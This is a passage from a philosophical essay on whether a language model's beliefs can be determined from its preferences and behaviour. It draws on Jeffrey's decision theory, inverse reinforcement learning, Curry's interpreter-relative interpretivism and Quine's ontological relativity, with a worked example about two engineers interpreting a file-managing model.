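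Searle's objection is much weaker when applied to M than to Quine's human speakers, because it depends on the knowledge each of us has of our own meanings, and neither Ann nor Ben is M. If M writes "By 'duplicate' I mean an exact copy", they have to interpret that sentence too, and it will be true under both interpretations if each adjusts the meaning of "exact copy" to match. An opponent of Quine could reply that M has its own first-person knowledge, but would need evidence of this other than what M writes.

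Searle would not make that reply, because he holds that a computer simulation of thinking does not think, just as a simulation of digestion does not digest. He allows that people could in principle build an artificial brain with the causal powers to think. But if M, running on a computer, only simulates thought, then it means nothing by its words and believes nothing about the archive. Ann and Ben, who attribute contrary beliefs to M, would then both be wrong for a reason unrelated to indeterminacy.

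## A worked example: two sets of beliefs and desires behind the same preferences

Rival assignments of belief and desire are much easier to produce than Quine's rival translation manuals, because a formula can turn one assignment into another that accounts for exactly the same preferences.

Suppose Ann and Ben now agree on one standard, close to Lewis's Rationalization Principle. Under this standard, an interpretation is correct only if M always prefers the option that is more desirable given the beliefs and desires the interpretation assigns to it. Even if Ann and Ben also agree on all of M's preferences, they can disagree about whether M believes the archive is a duplicate.

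### Jeffrey's decision theory

The formula comes from the decision theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), by the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Jeffrey treats the acts an agent can choose, the states of the world and the outcomes all as propositions, while other versions of decision theory separate them. He gives every proposition a probability P, the agent's credence in it, and a desirability U. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains desirability as news value, meaning how pleased the agent would be to learn that the proposition is true. M cannot make the archive a duplicate, but it might welcome the news that it is one. "M backs up the archive" is also a proposition, and M will back up the archive if that would be better news than any alternative open to it.

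Most propositions could be true in more than one way. The desirability of a proposition X is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. If those ways are w1, w2 and so on, then

U(X) = [P(w1)U(w1) + P(w2)U(w2) + …] / P(X).

An agent prefers X to Y when U(X) is greater than U(Y). The question for an interpreter is how much the preferences reveal about P and U. Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, presented the answer to philosophers. If P and U account for an agent's preferences, so do P' and U', where

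P'(X) = P(X)(cU(X) + d)

U'(X) = (aU(X) + b) / (cU(X) + d).

The numbers a, b, c and d can take any values that meet three conditions. First, ad − bc must be positive. Second, cU(X) + d must be positive for every X that has a desirability. Third, cU(T) + d must equal 1, where T is a tautology, a proposition that is true whatever happens.

A little algebra shows why this works. Multiplying out the first line gives P'(X) = cP(X)U(X) + dP(X). Both terms add up over the ways X could be true, so the new credences add up as probabilities should, and the second and third conditions keep them positive and make them total 1. Multiplying the two lines together gives P'(X)U'(X) = aP(X)U(X) + bP(X), which adds up in the same way, so U'(X) is again a probability-weighted average. Because ad − bc is positive, U' is higher wherever U is higher, so the order of preference stays the same.

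### Two interpretations of M

Suppose there are three possibilities that matter to M. The archive may be a duplicate whose deletion frees space on the disk, a duplicate whose deletion frees none, or not a duplicate at all. Ben gives these credences of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and desirabilities of 2, 0 and −1. Ann gets her interpretation from his by setting a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1. The conditions hold, since ad − bc is 1, the values of cU + d for the three possibilities are 2, 1 and 0.5, and U(T) is 0. Three possibilities make seven propositions that could be true:

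| Proposition | Credence (Ben) | Desirability (Ben) | Credence (Ann) | Desirability (Ann) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate, space freed | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Duplicate | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Duplicate, no space freed | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Not a duplicate, or space freed | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Tautology | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Not a duplicate, or no space freed | 0.75 | −0.67 | 0.5 | −1 |
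| Not a duplicate | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

Both columns of desirabilities rank the seven propositions in the same order, including the three tied at 0. But M's credence that the archive is a duplicate is 0.75 according to Ann and 0.5 according to Ben. If belief requires a credence of at least 0.7, M believes the archive is a duplicate on Ann's interpretation but not on Ben's.

The two interpretations produce the same preferences because the differences in belief and desire offset each other. Ann takes M to be more confident that the archive is a duplicate, but also to mind much more if it turns out to be the only copy. She explained the backup in roughly this way from the start.

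Other sets of beliefs and desires also fit M's preferences. Since U(T) is 0, d must be 1, so c alone determines the new credences, and M's credence in "duplicate" is 0.5(1 + c). The second condition allows any c between −0.5 and 1, so this credence could be anything between 0.25 and 1. With c = −0.45, M's credence that the archive is *not* a duplicate is 0.725, and a third engineer could say that M believes the opposite of what Ann thinks it believes.

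Neither more detailed propositions about M's situation nor new evidence would help decide between Ann's and Ben's attributions. The same formula applies to the more detailed propositions, provided that nothing is as bad as −2 on Ben's scale, where cU + d would fall to zero. If M learned that deleting the archive would free no space, that would rule out the first possibility, and both engineers could update their figures in the standard way. Ben would then give M a credence of one third in "duplicate" and Ann would give it one half, but the preferences they attribute to M would still match.

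### What would break the tie

The tie would disappear if there were no limit to how good or how bad things could be for M, but that is a strong assumption about a system that manages files. Without those limits, any nonzero c would make cU + d negative for some very good or very bad proposition. So c would have to be 0, and P' would be the same as P.

A better way is to find out which propositions M considers more likely. Ben's M considers "not a duplicate" more likely than "duplicate, space freed", while Ann's M considers it less likely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher James Joyce showed that preferences together with a "more likely than" relation, governed by suitable axioms, are enough to determine a unique probability function. Someone still has to establish what M considers more likely. If M simply writes "It probably isn't a duplicate", Ann and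 Ben will again disagree about whether it means what it writes.

The usual way to discover such judgements in people is to offer bets. Suppose the engineers unexpectedly offer M two bets with extra storage as the prize, one that pays out if the archive is a duplicate and one that pays out if it is not, and M is indifferent between them. Both Ben's and Ann's interpretations predict this indifference, so it doesn't prove that Ben is right. On Ben's interpretation, the prize adds 1 to the desirability of every possibility and M's credence that the archive is a duplicate is 0.5, so each bet has a desirability of 0.5. Ann's formula gives both bets a desirability of 0.4. On her interpretation, the prize adds 2 if the archive is not a duplicate and at most 0.67 if it is, so M stands to gain more from the less likely win.

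Ann's interpretation also has the odd consequence that M would treat its own choice of bet as evidence about the archive. M's credence in "duplicate" would be 0.8 conditional on taking the bet on a duplicate, but only 0.6 conditional on taking the other bet. One could reasonably reject her interpretation for that reason, but this adds a requirement about what M may believe that does not follow from its preferences alone.

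The statistician Leonard Savage built similar requirements into his own decision theory, in which an outcome is worth the same whatever state the world is in. Preferences that satisfy his axioms determine a unique probability function. To get this result, he has to assume a very rich set of acts, including, for every outcome, an act that produces it in every state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this would include an act that brings total bliss to everyone even if a meteor has wiped out humanity. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) raise a more practical worry about betting. They doubt that a language model would care about money even if it had a bank account, and they recommend looking for beliefs inside the network.

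Ann and Ben could also return to Lewis's principle of charity. If M has read that three quarters of the archives in the catalogue are duplicates and knows nothing else about this one, 0.75 is the more reasonable credence, which favours Ann. Philosophers disagree about how much such considerations can settle. *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation* (Elliott 2021) defends Lewis's later view that radically different systems of belief and desire can fit both a person's evidence and their choices, so an interpreter also has to exclude some systems as ineligible. Elliott says the usual view is that when several interpretations tie for best, it is indeterminate which of them is true, though this conclusion requires premises beyond the tie itself.

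### Do the two interpretations really differ?

The philosopher Lyle Zynda concluded from a related kind of non-uniqueness that much of what we say about credences describes nothing real. He noticed that one can also explain a person's preferences with numbers that break the laws of probability, if one changes the rule for combining those numbers with desires. In 2000 he proposed that all such representations are notational variants, like readings on two temperature scales, and that only the features they share are real. In the cases he considered, the representations rank events in the same order of likelihood. On his view, it may be a fact that someone thinks rain is more likely than snow, but not that they think it is twice as likely.

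By Zynda's test, even less about M is real, because Ann and Ben disagree about which propositions are more likely than others. Their interpretations do share M's credence in any proposition it finds exactly as desirable as the tautology, since cU + d then equals 1 and the formula does not change the proposition's probability. One such proposition is that the archive is a duplicate and deleting it would free no space, so M's credence in it is 0.25 on every version. M's credence that the archive is a duplicate would not be a real feature of M by this test.

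Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that Zynda gives up too much. It is hard to explain why someone chooses instantly between some bets but has to think about others if there are no facts about how much more likely they think one thing is than another. It is also hard to explain why one person asserts something and another does not if their degrees of belief cannot be compared. These objections are stronger for M, because a theory that cannot be used to distinguish a confident M from an undecided one lacks most of what people want from talk of belief.

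Meacham and Weisberg reject the idea that preferences determine credences. They point out that a bank machine can be represented as a tireless human teller without being one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the credences and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. A theory that calculates credences from preferences would wrongly assign Holmes his old credences. Someone who thinks credences cannot change in this way while preferences stay the same will reject the example. But Meacham and Weisberg can also point out that beliefs are connected to perception, memory and emotions such as fear, as well as to preferences, and it is hard to see why only the connection to preferences should count. If they are right, one of the engineers may be mistaken about M, and the engineers should look beyond M's preferences to find the mistake.

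### Inferring goals from behaviour

Computer scientists face a version of this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where they try to infer an agent's goals from its behavior. They represent the goals as a reward function, which scores the actions available in each situation. To infer the reward function, they need to assume something about how well the agent pursues its goals.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. They split an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the agent's rationality and biases. Even an observer who knows what the agent would do in every situation cannot recover R, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the same behaviour. For example, M's habit of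 copying files before it deletes them fits a desire to preserve data if the planner chooses the best means, and fits a desire to destroy data equally well if the planner always chooses the worst.

Favoring simpler pairs does not rule out such perverse ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it, and found that reversing both the goal and the planner adds very little to the program. Some of the shortest programs describe absurd pairs, such as an agent that has no goals and just behaves as it does, or one whose only goal in each situation is to do what it in fact does. Armstrong and Mindermann argued less formally that a sensible account of a human being would be longer, since it has to specify every bias and its strength. An observer therefore needs what they call normative assumptions about which goals are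 likely and what counts as roughly rational, which observation does not supply.

Davidson's principle of charity is an assumption of this kind. Ann and Ben have already adopted such a principle, because their standard requires M to be rational. This requirement rules out the interpretation on which M wants to destroy data, but it does not favor either of their own interpretations, because both make M perfectly rational.

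Later work shows that goals remain ambiguous even if one knows how the agent plans. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, found that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, no matter how much data there is. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which rewards an observer cannot tell apart under the most common assumptions about planning, including perfect planning and planning with random errors. They also determined how wrong such an assumption can be before the inferred goals become wrong. They think researchers will never eliminate either the ambiguity or the errors in these assumptions, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

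The opposite problem is to infer an agent's beliefs when its goal is known. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and aims to help as many patients as possible. It knows that the first treatment helps 40 per cent of ordinary patients and the second helps 60 per cent. Suppose that another drug holds every patient's blood pressure at a certain level. The AI might believe that the first treatment would then help 20 per cent of patients and the second 80 per cent, or that the first would help 80 per cent and the second 40 per cent. Both beliefs fit everything the AI has done so far, but they would lead it to choose different treatments for patients on that drug.

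This is ordinary underdetermination, because someone could give the AI such patients and see which treatment it chooses. With enough tests of this kind, an observer can sometimes recover all the relevant beliefs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt that shows how to extract an agent's model of cause and effect from its behaviour. The theorem applies if the agent keeps succeeding when its environment changes and the observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve.

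Knowing M's goals would settle the dispute between Ann and Ben too. If M's desirabilities for the three possibilities are 2, 0 and −1, Ann's figures are wrong, and so are all the others that the formula generates from Ben's. But the engineers know only what they trained M to do, and M may have ended up with different goals. To find out what its goals are, they would have to interpret its behaviour, which requires knowing what it believes.

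## The view that beliefs hold relative to an interpreter

Ann and Ben might run every possible test on M and still disagree about what it believes. On Devin Sanchez Curry's account of belief, both could be right, because M believes something or fails to believe it only relative to an interpreter, just as a café is on the left only relative to someone facing a particular way.

### The priest and the deacon

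*Interpretivism and norms* (Curry 2020) opens with a priest and a deacon at a Roman Catholic church discussing how to counsel a parishioner. She has been asking awkward questions about the resurrection of Jesus and has told her Bible study group that she is "not so sure about the whole Easter thing". But she also attends mass every Sunday, professes her faith in the Apostles' Creed and never misses a parish barbecue.

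The deacon takes her at her word, concludes that she disbelieves in the resurrection, and wants to bring her to believe in it. The priest regards thoughtful participation in the life of the church as the surest sign of belief, so he concludes that she does believe and wants to strengthen her belief. Curry stipulates that the two men agree about everything else, including what she thinks and feels at each moment, what she intends, and which gospel passages make her raise a sceptical eyebrow. Their disagreement affects what they will say to her, but watching her for longer would not settle it.

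Curry explains the disagreement by saying that the two men have different models of belief in the resurrection. An interpreter's model of a belief is a conception of how someone with that belief would tend to act, react, think and feel. The deacon's model centres on accepting the creed, and the priest's on taking part in the life of the church. The parishioner's dispositions fit the priest's model but not the deacon's. In general:

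x believes that p, relative to interpreter i, if and only if x's dispositions sufficiently fit i's model of someone who believes that p.

Interpreters may also differ over how close the fit has to be. Two people could expect the same things of a believer and still disagree about the parishioner, because only one of them would overlook a few expressions of doubt.

Curry adapts this definition from Schwitzgebel, who wrote in 2002 that to believe something is to match the stereotype of that belief to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects. Schwitzgebel treats each belief as having one stereotype, while admitting that this is not strictly true. Curry gives much more weight to the differences between people's stereotypes.

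If the deacon adopted the priest's model, the parishioner would then believe in the resurrection relative to the deacon, although nothing about her had changed. Curry holds that the deacon's earlier statement would still have been correct, because it accurately described how she compared with the model he had at the time. The parishioner could not settle the matter by declaring what she believes, because she has her own model, and so there is a third answer relative to her. She may know things about her thoughts and feelings that the two men do not, but Curry doubts that people have direct access to their own beliefs.

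Curry limits the account to what he calls attitudes of belief, the beliefs that people attribute to one another in everyday life. He distinguishes them from cognitive states of belief, the internal states that some cognitive scientists posit to explain how minds represent their surroundings and produce behaviour. He takes no position on whether these cognitive states exist, but he says that whether the parishioner has one does not depend on who interprets her. This limit matters for language models because researchers who look inside a network for beliefs are usually looking for something like a cognitive state.

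### The comparison with colour

Suppose a ripe raspberry looks dull red to Curry and a brighter red to a black bear, no matter how often they look or in what light. Curry holds that neither misperceives it. The raspberry is dull relative to his visual system and bright relative to the bear's, and he can discover that it is bright for the bear without seeing it that way himself. Similarly, the priest could come to understand the deacon's model, notice that the parishioner does not fit it, and accept that the deacon had described her correctly.

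The bear may be better than Curry at finding raspberries among leaves, but Curry does not conclude that his own perception is mistaken. He reasons the same way about models of belief. One model might be better for predicting the parishioner's questions and another for keeping the parish together. The deacon might have good reason to switch to a more useful model, but that would not make his old one inaccurate.

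The comparison clarifies the view more than it supports it, since someone who thinks colours are physical properties of surfaces will not grant that the raspberry has two colours. The cases also differ, because nobody can argue Curry into seeing the raspberry as bright, but the priest might argue the deacon into a new conception of faith. The deacon might then say that he had been wrong about the parishioner, and Curry would have to reply that the deacon had not been wrong.

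### Evidence that people's models differ

Curry cites several kinds of evidence that people's models differ, as they must for the account to be of much interest. The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Chris Frith argued in 2014 that culture strongly affects how people learn to think about beliefs. People in collectivist cultures are less likely than people in individualist ones to attribute abnormal beliefs to their compatriots. People whose language has few words for mental states seem to have coarser models of belief. Within a single society, people have more nuanced models of their own group's beliefs than of outsiders'.

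The philosopher Shannon Spaulding discusses the case of Eric Garner, who died in 2014 after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold. She points out that intelligent and well-meaning people with the same evidence disagreed profoundly about how to interpret those involved. Philosophers disagree in the same way about Juliet, a standard example of someone who sincerely says that black and white students are equally intelligent but whose reactions show racial bias. Schwitzgebel thinks she is in between believing and not believing what she says. Tamar Gendler thinks she does believe it, and attributes her reactions to a more automatic state that Gendler calls "alief".

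Juliet is the best of these examples for Curry's purposes, because the philosophers agree about her dispositions and differ only over what to call them. The cultural findings are less direct evidence. People might avoid attributing odd beliefs to their compatriots out of loyalty, and observers of the Garner case might have noticed different things or trusted different witnesses. Curry says that only some of the factors Spaulding lists concern how people model beliefs. He also expects conflicts like the one in the parish to be unusual, because parents, teachers and peers press people to think about belief in similar ways. The priest and the deacon will therefore agree about most parishioners.

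Even if people clearly differed in the models they use to attribute beliefs, that would not show that each model determines what is true relative to the person using it. Doctors may have different conceptions of a typical case of malaria, but whether a patient has malaria depends on a parasite in the blood. Krzysztof Posłajko, a critic of Curry's, similarly argues that someone could accept that people use models to attribute beliefs and still think that beliefs are definite states in the head, which the models help us guess at.

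### A misleading name

Curry calls the situation in the parish "intersubjective indeterminacy", meaning only that no single answer about what the parishioner believes holds for every interpreter. The term is easy to confuse with Quine's thesis, but Curry thinks the way the parishioner's dispositions compare with the deacon's model makes the deacon's statement true, and that something equally definite makes the priest's statement true.

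Posłajko took Curry to say that it is sometimes objectively indeterminate what a person believes. In *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism*, Curry (2023) replies that he has never committed himself to that, and that what someone believes is usually, and perhaps always, objectively determinate once we specify the interpreter. In the terms used here, he defends interpreter-relativity.

### Ann and Ben's models

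Like the priest and the deacon, Ann and Ben have different models of the belief that the archive is a duplicate. Ann expects a system with that belief to say so when asked, and to answer related questions accordingly. Ben expects it to treat the archive as expendable. M does what Ann expects but not what Ben expects. On Curry's account, M believes relative to Ann, but not relative to Ben, that the archive is a duplicate.

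A third engineer might expect a believer to feel surprised on learning that no other copy existed. Curry's models include dispositions to feel as well as to act. If M feels nothing, it lacks the belief relative to this engineer, whatever it says about the archive or does with it.

Once Ann and Ben understand each other's models, they can agree about all of this, and the remaining question is which model the company should use. Ann's is more useful for predicting what M will tell customers, and Ben's for predicting what M will do before it deletes a file. Curry treats the choice of model as a practical question, separate from what M believes.

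The account does not help with the numerical example, though. Ann and Ben applied the same standard in that example, and both sets of figures met it, so adding "relative to Ann" or "relative to Ben" would not explain why the figures differ.

### Comparing the subject with oneself

On an older proposal, interpreters attribute beliefs by comparing the subject with themselves. Roughly, when Smith says "John believes that it's raining", Smith is saying that John is in the state that would normally cause Smith to say "It's raining". Fodor and Lepore discuss this proposal in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, with reference to the philosopher Stephen Stich, who examined it in a 1983 book.

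The comparison becomes harder the less the subject resembles the attributor. Fodor and Lepore imagine that Smith's three-year-old child hears him talking about the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates sentences true because of their meaning from those true because of how the world is. The child thinks that Smith must have some beliefs about this that the child cannot understand or express. The child seems to be right, but on the proposal this thought is a contradiction. It implies both that Smith is in a state that would normally lead the child to say something about the distinction and that there is no such state.

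People who interpret language models may be in the child's position. Suppose M sorts files by a statistical feature that no engineer has a word for. Ann might suspect that M has beliefs about the files that she cannot put into words. But if attributing a belief means comparing M with herself, her suspicion makes no sense. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* raises similar problems about attributing beliefs to animals.

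Bees can see ultraviolet light, and it would be wrong to deny that they perceive ultraviolet colours just because we can't. Lions and humans care about different things, and *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* concludes that a correct interpretation of a lion should reflect the lion's interests, not the human interpreter's.

Curry's account handles such cases better, because an interpreter can have a model of what a bee or a language model would do without being able to enter a similar state. But the account requires some actual interpreter to have a conception of the belief. If nobody has a conception of the feature by which M sorts files, M has no beliefs about it relative to anyone. Curry could reply that once someone forms the conception, M will count as having had the beliefs earlier too. He says something similar about early humans who lived before anyone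 interpreted anyone. On his view, they had beliefs relative to the models of people who imagine them now.

Fodor and Lepore reject the proposal but point out that it is compatible with full realism about belief. Philosophers usually treat believing as a relation between a creature, its mental state and a proposition, and the proposal adds the interpreter as a fourth term. Whether John is in the state that would normally cause Smith to say "It's raining" is still a matter of fact, and if he is, Smith's attribution is simply true. According to Fodor and Lepore, the factual status of such attributions is in doubt only if there is no fact about whether John's state and Smith's are of the same kind, and adding the interpreter gives no reason to think that. They note that Stich, too, drew only methodological conclusions from the proposal and did not deny that there are beliefs.

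The same holds for Curry's version. The engineers can run M under many conditions and find out whether it treats the archive as expendable. They are testing for this disposition because of Ben's model, but the result depends on M.

### Community standards

The philosopher Bruno Mölder agrees that having a belief depends on interpretation, but he does not let each interpreter set the standard. In *Belief*, he says that people have the mental states that are "canonically ascribable" to them. A canonical ascription fits together the available information about a subject's behaviour, circumstances, background and other mental states, and would not need revision if someone made it. Ordinary people can make canonical ascriptions, but a whimsical ascription that ignores the evidence does not qualify.

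As Curry reads him, Mölder takes the standard from the community. An ascription is canonical if competent members of the community would have no warranted objection to it. The disagreement between the priest and the deacon is then a reason to look for a mistake, and the correct answer depends on which of them interprets the parishioner the way a normal, well-informed member would.

Curry asks whether this community is the congregation, the diocese, Western culture or everyone who attributes beliefs. He also argues that a community's model is only an abstraction from the models of its members, so it cannot make an unusual member's attribution false. This second argument is weaker, because the meaning of a word also depends on how individual speakers use it, yet a speaker who uses "arthritis" for a pain in the thigh has made a mistake.

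It is especially hard to decide which community to consult about M. Engineers, customers and the general public may expect different things of a believer, and they formed those expectations by dealing with people. Few people repeatedly say that a file is a duplicate while carefully preserving it every time, so these communities may never have needed a standard for such a case.

### Attributors and assessors

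If Ann and Ben are each describing M in relation to a different model, they may seem to be talking past each other, like people in London and Madrid reporting their own weather. Whether they are depends on the kind of relativity involved. On Curry's view, the truth of an attribution depends on the model of the person who makes it. The philosopher John MacFarlane has developed a different kind of relativism, on which the truth of a statement can depend on who assesses it. Curry says he is not proposing relativism of this kind.

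The two kinds give different results for Ann's statement that M believes the archive is a duplicate:

| Who assesses Ann's statement | Truth depends on the attributor's model | Truth depends on the assessor's model |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | True | True |
| Ben | True | False |
| Ann, after adopting Ben's model | True | False |

If truth depends on the attributor, Ben should accept what Ann said, although he would not use the same words himself. If it depends on the assessor, Ben should reject her statement and she should reject his, so they disagree even though neither is mistaken by his or her own standards. Ann should also take back her statement if she adopts Ben's model. That may be closer to how people talk when they change their minds about what someone believes, which is a point in favour of the assessor version. Curry can reply that Ann and Ben can still disagree about which model to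 use.

Posłajko objects that Curry leaves the relation between beliefs and models too vague. Curry borrows a definition of relativism from the philosopher Paul Boghossian, on which truths in some domain turn out to involve an unexpected relation to a parameter. As Boghossian noticed, the definition leaves open whether the parameter is part of what a speaker asserts or only part of the conditions under which the assertion is true. If Ann is asserting something about her own model, she and Ben were answering different questions. If not, Curry needs to explain how her model affects the truth of what she asserts.

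### Whether an interpreter can be wrong

If what M believes depends on Ann, it may seem that Ann cannot be wrong about it. This objection grew out of Byrne's criticism of a different view, that people believe exactly what an ideal interpreter would judge them to believe. In one version of that view, the interpreter uses our everyday methods without ever misapplying them and can watch the subject through hidden cameras.

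Byrne imagines that you are walking alone in a forest and see a rabbit. You give no sign of having seen it, and by the end of the walk you have forgotten it. You believed for a moment that there was a rabbit ahead, since you would have mentioned it to a hunter if you had met one. But an interpreter who knew only what you actually did would miss this belief. To discover it, the interpreter would have to know what you would have done in situations that never arose, and nobody who interprets people in ordinary life knows much about that.

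Posłajko built a dilemma from such problems. If the interpreter whose judgements settle what people believe is ideal, the theory has little to do with how people actually interpret one another. If the interpreter is an ordinary person, that person's judgements are automatically correct, and nobody can be mistaken about what someone else believes.

In *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence*, Curry (2021) answers that beliefs depend on interpreters' models, not on their judgements. His example is George, who pretends to be an ethical vegetarian to impress his new boss, Nadia. She hears him denounce factory farming, sees him refuse meat several times, and concludes that he believes eating meat is wrong. Her model of this belief includes avoiding meat when alone and denouncing factory farms sincerely. George does neither, so he does not fit her model, and her judgement is false by her own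 standard.

This also explains the rabbit case. You were disposed to tell a hunter about the rabbit, so you fitted an ordinary model of the belief even though nobody judged that you did. Ann could be mistaken about M in the same way as Nadia about George. If M calls the archive a duplicate only when the question contains the word "duplicate", and calls it unique when asked whether it is the only copy, then M does not fit Ann's model and she is wrong to attribute the belief.

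Posłajko accepts that this leaves room for error, but it does not leave room for every error that people seem to make, because a model itself can only be more or less useful. Curry considers a priest who thinks that believing in the resurrection consists in supporting the Alabama football team and not laughing when the priest's toupee slips. Curry replies that this would hardly be a model of belief, since a model of belief has to model someone as taking the world to be a certain way. He adds that people do not develop such models, because they would be useless and other people would correct them. The first reply rules out the priest's model, but it still allows a wide range of strange models of how someone who took Jesus to have risen would act.

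### What interpreters contribute

Posłajko's main remaining objection is that Curry never explains how models make beliefs exist. He suggests keeping the simpler view that to believe something is to have certain dispositions, and accepting that in some cases there is no right answer. He thinks relativity to interpreters is one philosophical explanation of such cases, but that the cases don't establish it.

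Curry replies that the simpler view is incomplete. People have countless dispositions, and someone who thinks beliefs are made up of dispositions has to say which ones make up a single belief. One could say that they all arise from the same internal state, but then the belief might as well be that state. Curry thinks the only other principled answer is that interpreters' models group them. He compares this with the nutritiousness of a peach. A peach would contain the same chemicals if nothing could digest it, but there would be no reason to call any of them nutrients. He also uses the example of money. Metal discs, pieces of paper and entries in digital ledgers can all be the same currency only because of how people treat them.

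The peach illustrates how a property can depend on something outside the object that has it, but not that belief is such a property. Mölder discusses a contrasting example from Posłajko. A boulder is a rock more than 25.6 centimetres across. People chose that figure arbitrarily, but the rocks would be just as large if nobody had classified them. Perhaps people likewise chose which dispositions to call a belief, and M has those dispositions or lacks them regardless of anyone's model.

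Mölder answers that a tape measure is enough to identify a boulder, but applying the word "belief" always takes interpretation. An interpreter has to fit together many kinds of information in a way that no explicit rule captures. If he is right, belief differs from size, but this supports Curry's appeal to individual interpreters no more than Mölder's appeal to a community of competent ones. Curry and Posłajko still disagree about whether beliefs are real. In *Beliefs Are Real(ly for Social Animals)*, Curry argues that socially constructed beliefs both exist and are real, while in *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, Posłajko maintains that beliefs exist but are not real.

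### The regress of interpreters

Relative to Ann's model, M believes that the archive is a duplicate. But having a model of belief seems to involve having attitudes, such as expecting believers to say what they believe. If all attitudes are relative to an interpreter, Ann has this expectation only relative to someone else, perhaps Carol. The same holds for Carol, so the series of interpreters either never ends or returns to someone already in it. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* quotes the philosopher Robert Williams, who raised this objection to a reading of Dennett and warned of "a morass of circularities".

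An endless regress is harmful if each step has to be settled before the one that depends on it. Ancestry is a harmless case, because we can establish who Ann's mother is without tracing the whole line of her ancestors. Byrne describes a harmful regress in which an interpreter must know whether thinking Martians control a body before deciding whether the body has a mind. The Martians may be puppets of Venusians, the Venusians puppets of Plutonians, and so on, in which case the interpreter can never reach a final opinion about the body.

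The philosopher Tad Zawidzki proposes to stop the regress by treating interpretation as itself a pattern of behaviour, which some creatures exhibit and developmental psychologists can study. Other interpreters can interpret this pattern in the same way, but it exists whether or not they do. On this reply, M's belief depends on how Ann is disposed to classify things, and she can have those dispositions without Carol interpreting her.

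Curry could adopt this reply, since he thinks scientists can study the models that interpreters use, but he would then face an awkward choice about what a model is. If Ann's model is an internal state that represents how believers behave, then at least one state represents something independently of any interpreter, and a critic will ask why a state inside M could not represent the archive as a duplicate in the same way. Curry can accept this, because he allows for cognitive states of belief, but anyone who wants to understand M might then find those states more interesting than the attitudes his account describes. If Ann's model is instead only a set of dispositions to classify, she has classified a limited number of cases, and someone has to explain how her dispositions extend to a case as unusual as M's.

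### When the interpreter is another AI system

By 2025, researchers had trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in English. Suppose the engineers train such a model, D, to describe M. They record M's activations while M writes about the archive and give them to D. When they ask whether M takes the archive to be a duplicate, D answers yes.

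D has information that no human interpreter could take in directly, but this does not remove the kind of relativity Curry describes, since the priest and the deacon already agreed about everything relevant. D's answers depend on its model of belief, which depends partly on how the engineers trained it. Suppose they told M various things, recorded its activations, and rewarded D for reporting what they had told M. D would then have learned to detect what M has been told, whether or not M accepts it. If they had rewarded D for predicting what M does with files, D's answers would be closer to Ben's.

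D may not have a model of belief. Curry's account requires an actual interpreter with a working conception of the belief. Ann and Ben could disagree about whether D has such a conception, just as they disagree about M, because this is a question about D's attitudes. Zawidzki's reply is easier to apply to D than to people, because the engineers can give D thousands of recordings and find out exactly which ones lead it to answer yes. They can then describe D's standard without deciding whether D has beliefs about M.

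The engineers will find it harder to tell whether D has made a mistake. If Nadia learned that George eats burgers at home, she would withdraw her judgement, which shows that it was an error by her own standard. But D may repeat its answer whatever the engineers tell it. When D's answer differs from Ann's, they may be unable to say whether D has misjudged M's dispositions or is correctly applying an unfamiliar model to them. Curry expected human models to stay reasonable because other people correct the odd ones, but D has not developed among people who do this. If D has learned to answer yes whenever M's activations carry any trace of the word "duplicate", only further testing will reveal it.

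The engineers could train a second interpreter, E, on M's treatment of files, and E might answer no. If D and E both count as interpreters and both judge M correctly by their own standards, then M believes, relative to D but not to E, that the archive is a duplicate. The engineers could train hundreds more interpreters, each on different examples. Mölder could refuse to count most of them as competent members of any community. Curry's view has no such restriction, so before the company relies on an answer from D or E, it needs to find out which of M's dispositions that answer tracks.

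## Whether indeterminacy can be turned into relativity: Quine, Field, Davidson and Dennett

Quine held that nothing settles what a word refers to, but that we can sensibly say what it refers to relative to a background language. If he was right on both points, indeterminacy and interpreter-relativity may be compatible. Perhaps nothing makes Ann's interpretation of M true rather than Ben's, yet M believes one thing relative to hers and another relative to his. The philosophers Hartry Field and Donald Davidson thought Quine was entitled only to the claim of indeterminacy, even about reference.

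### Position, velocity and reference

Quine combines the two claims in "Ontological Relativity" (1968). The arguments about "gavagai" and proxy functions apply to English too, so nothing settles whether a speaker's own word "rabbit" refers to rabbits or to rabbit stages. Quine sees that this conclusion threatens the argument itself, which makes no sense unless referring to rabbits differs from referring to rabbit stages.

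He finds a solution in physics. Suppose a passenger walks forward at 5 km/h through a train travelling at 100 km/h. Her speed is 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the track. On the relational view of space, there is no further fact about her absolute speed. We would need another frame of reference to say how the track is moving. In practice, we end such questions by pointing at something, such as the track.

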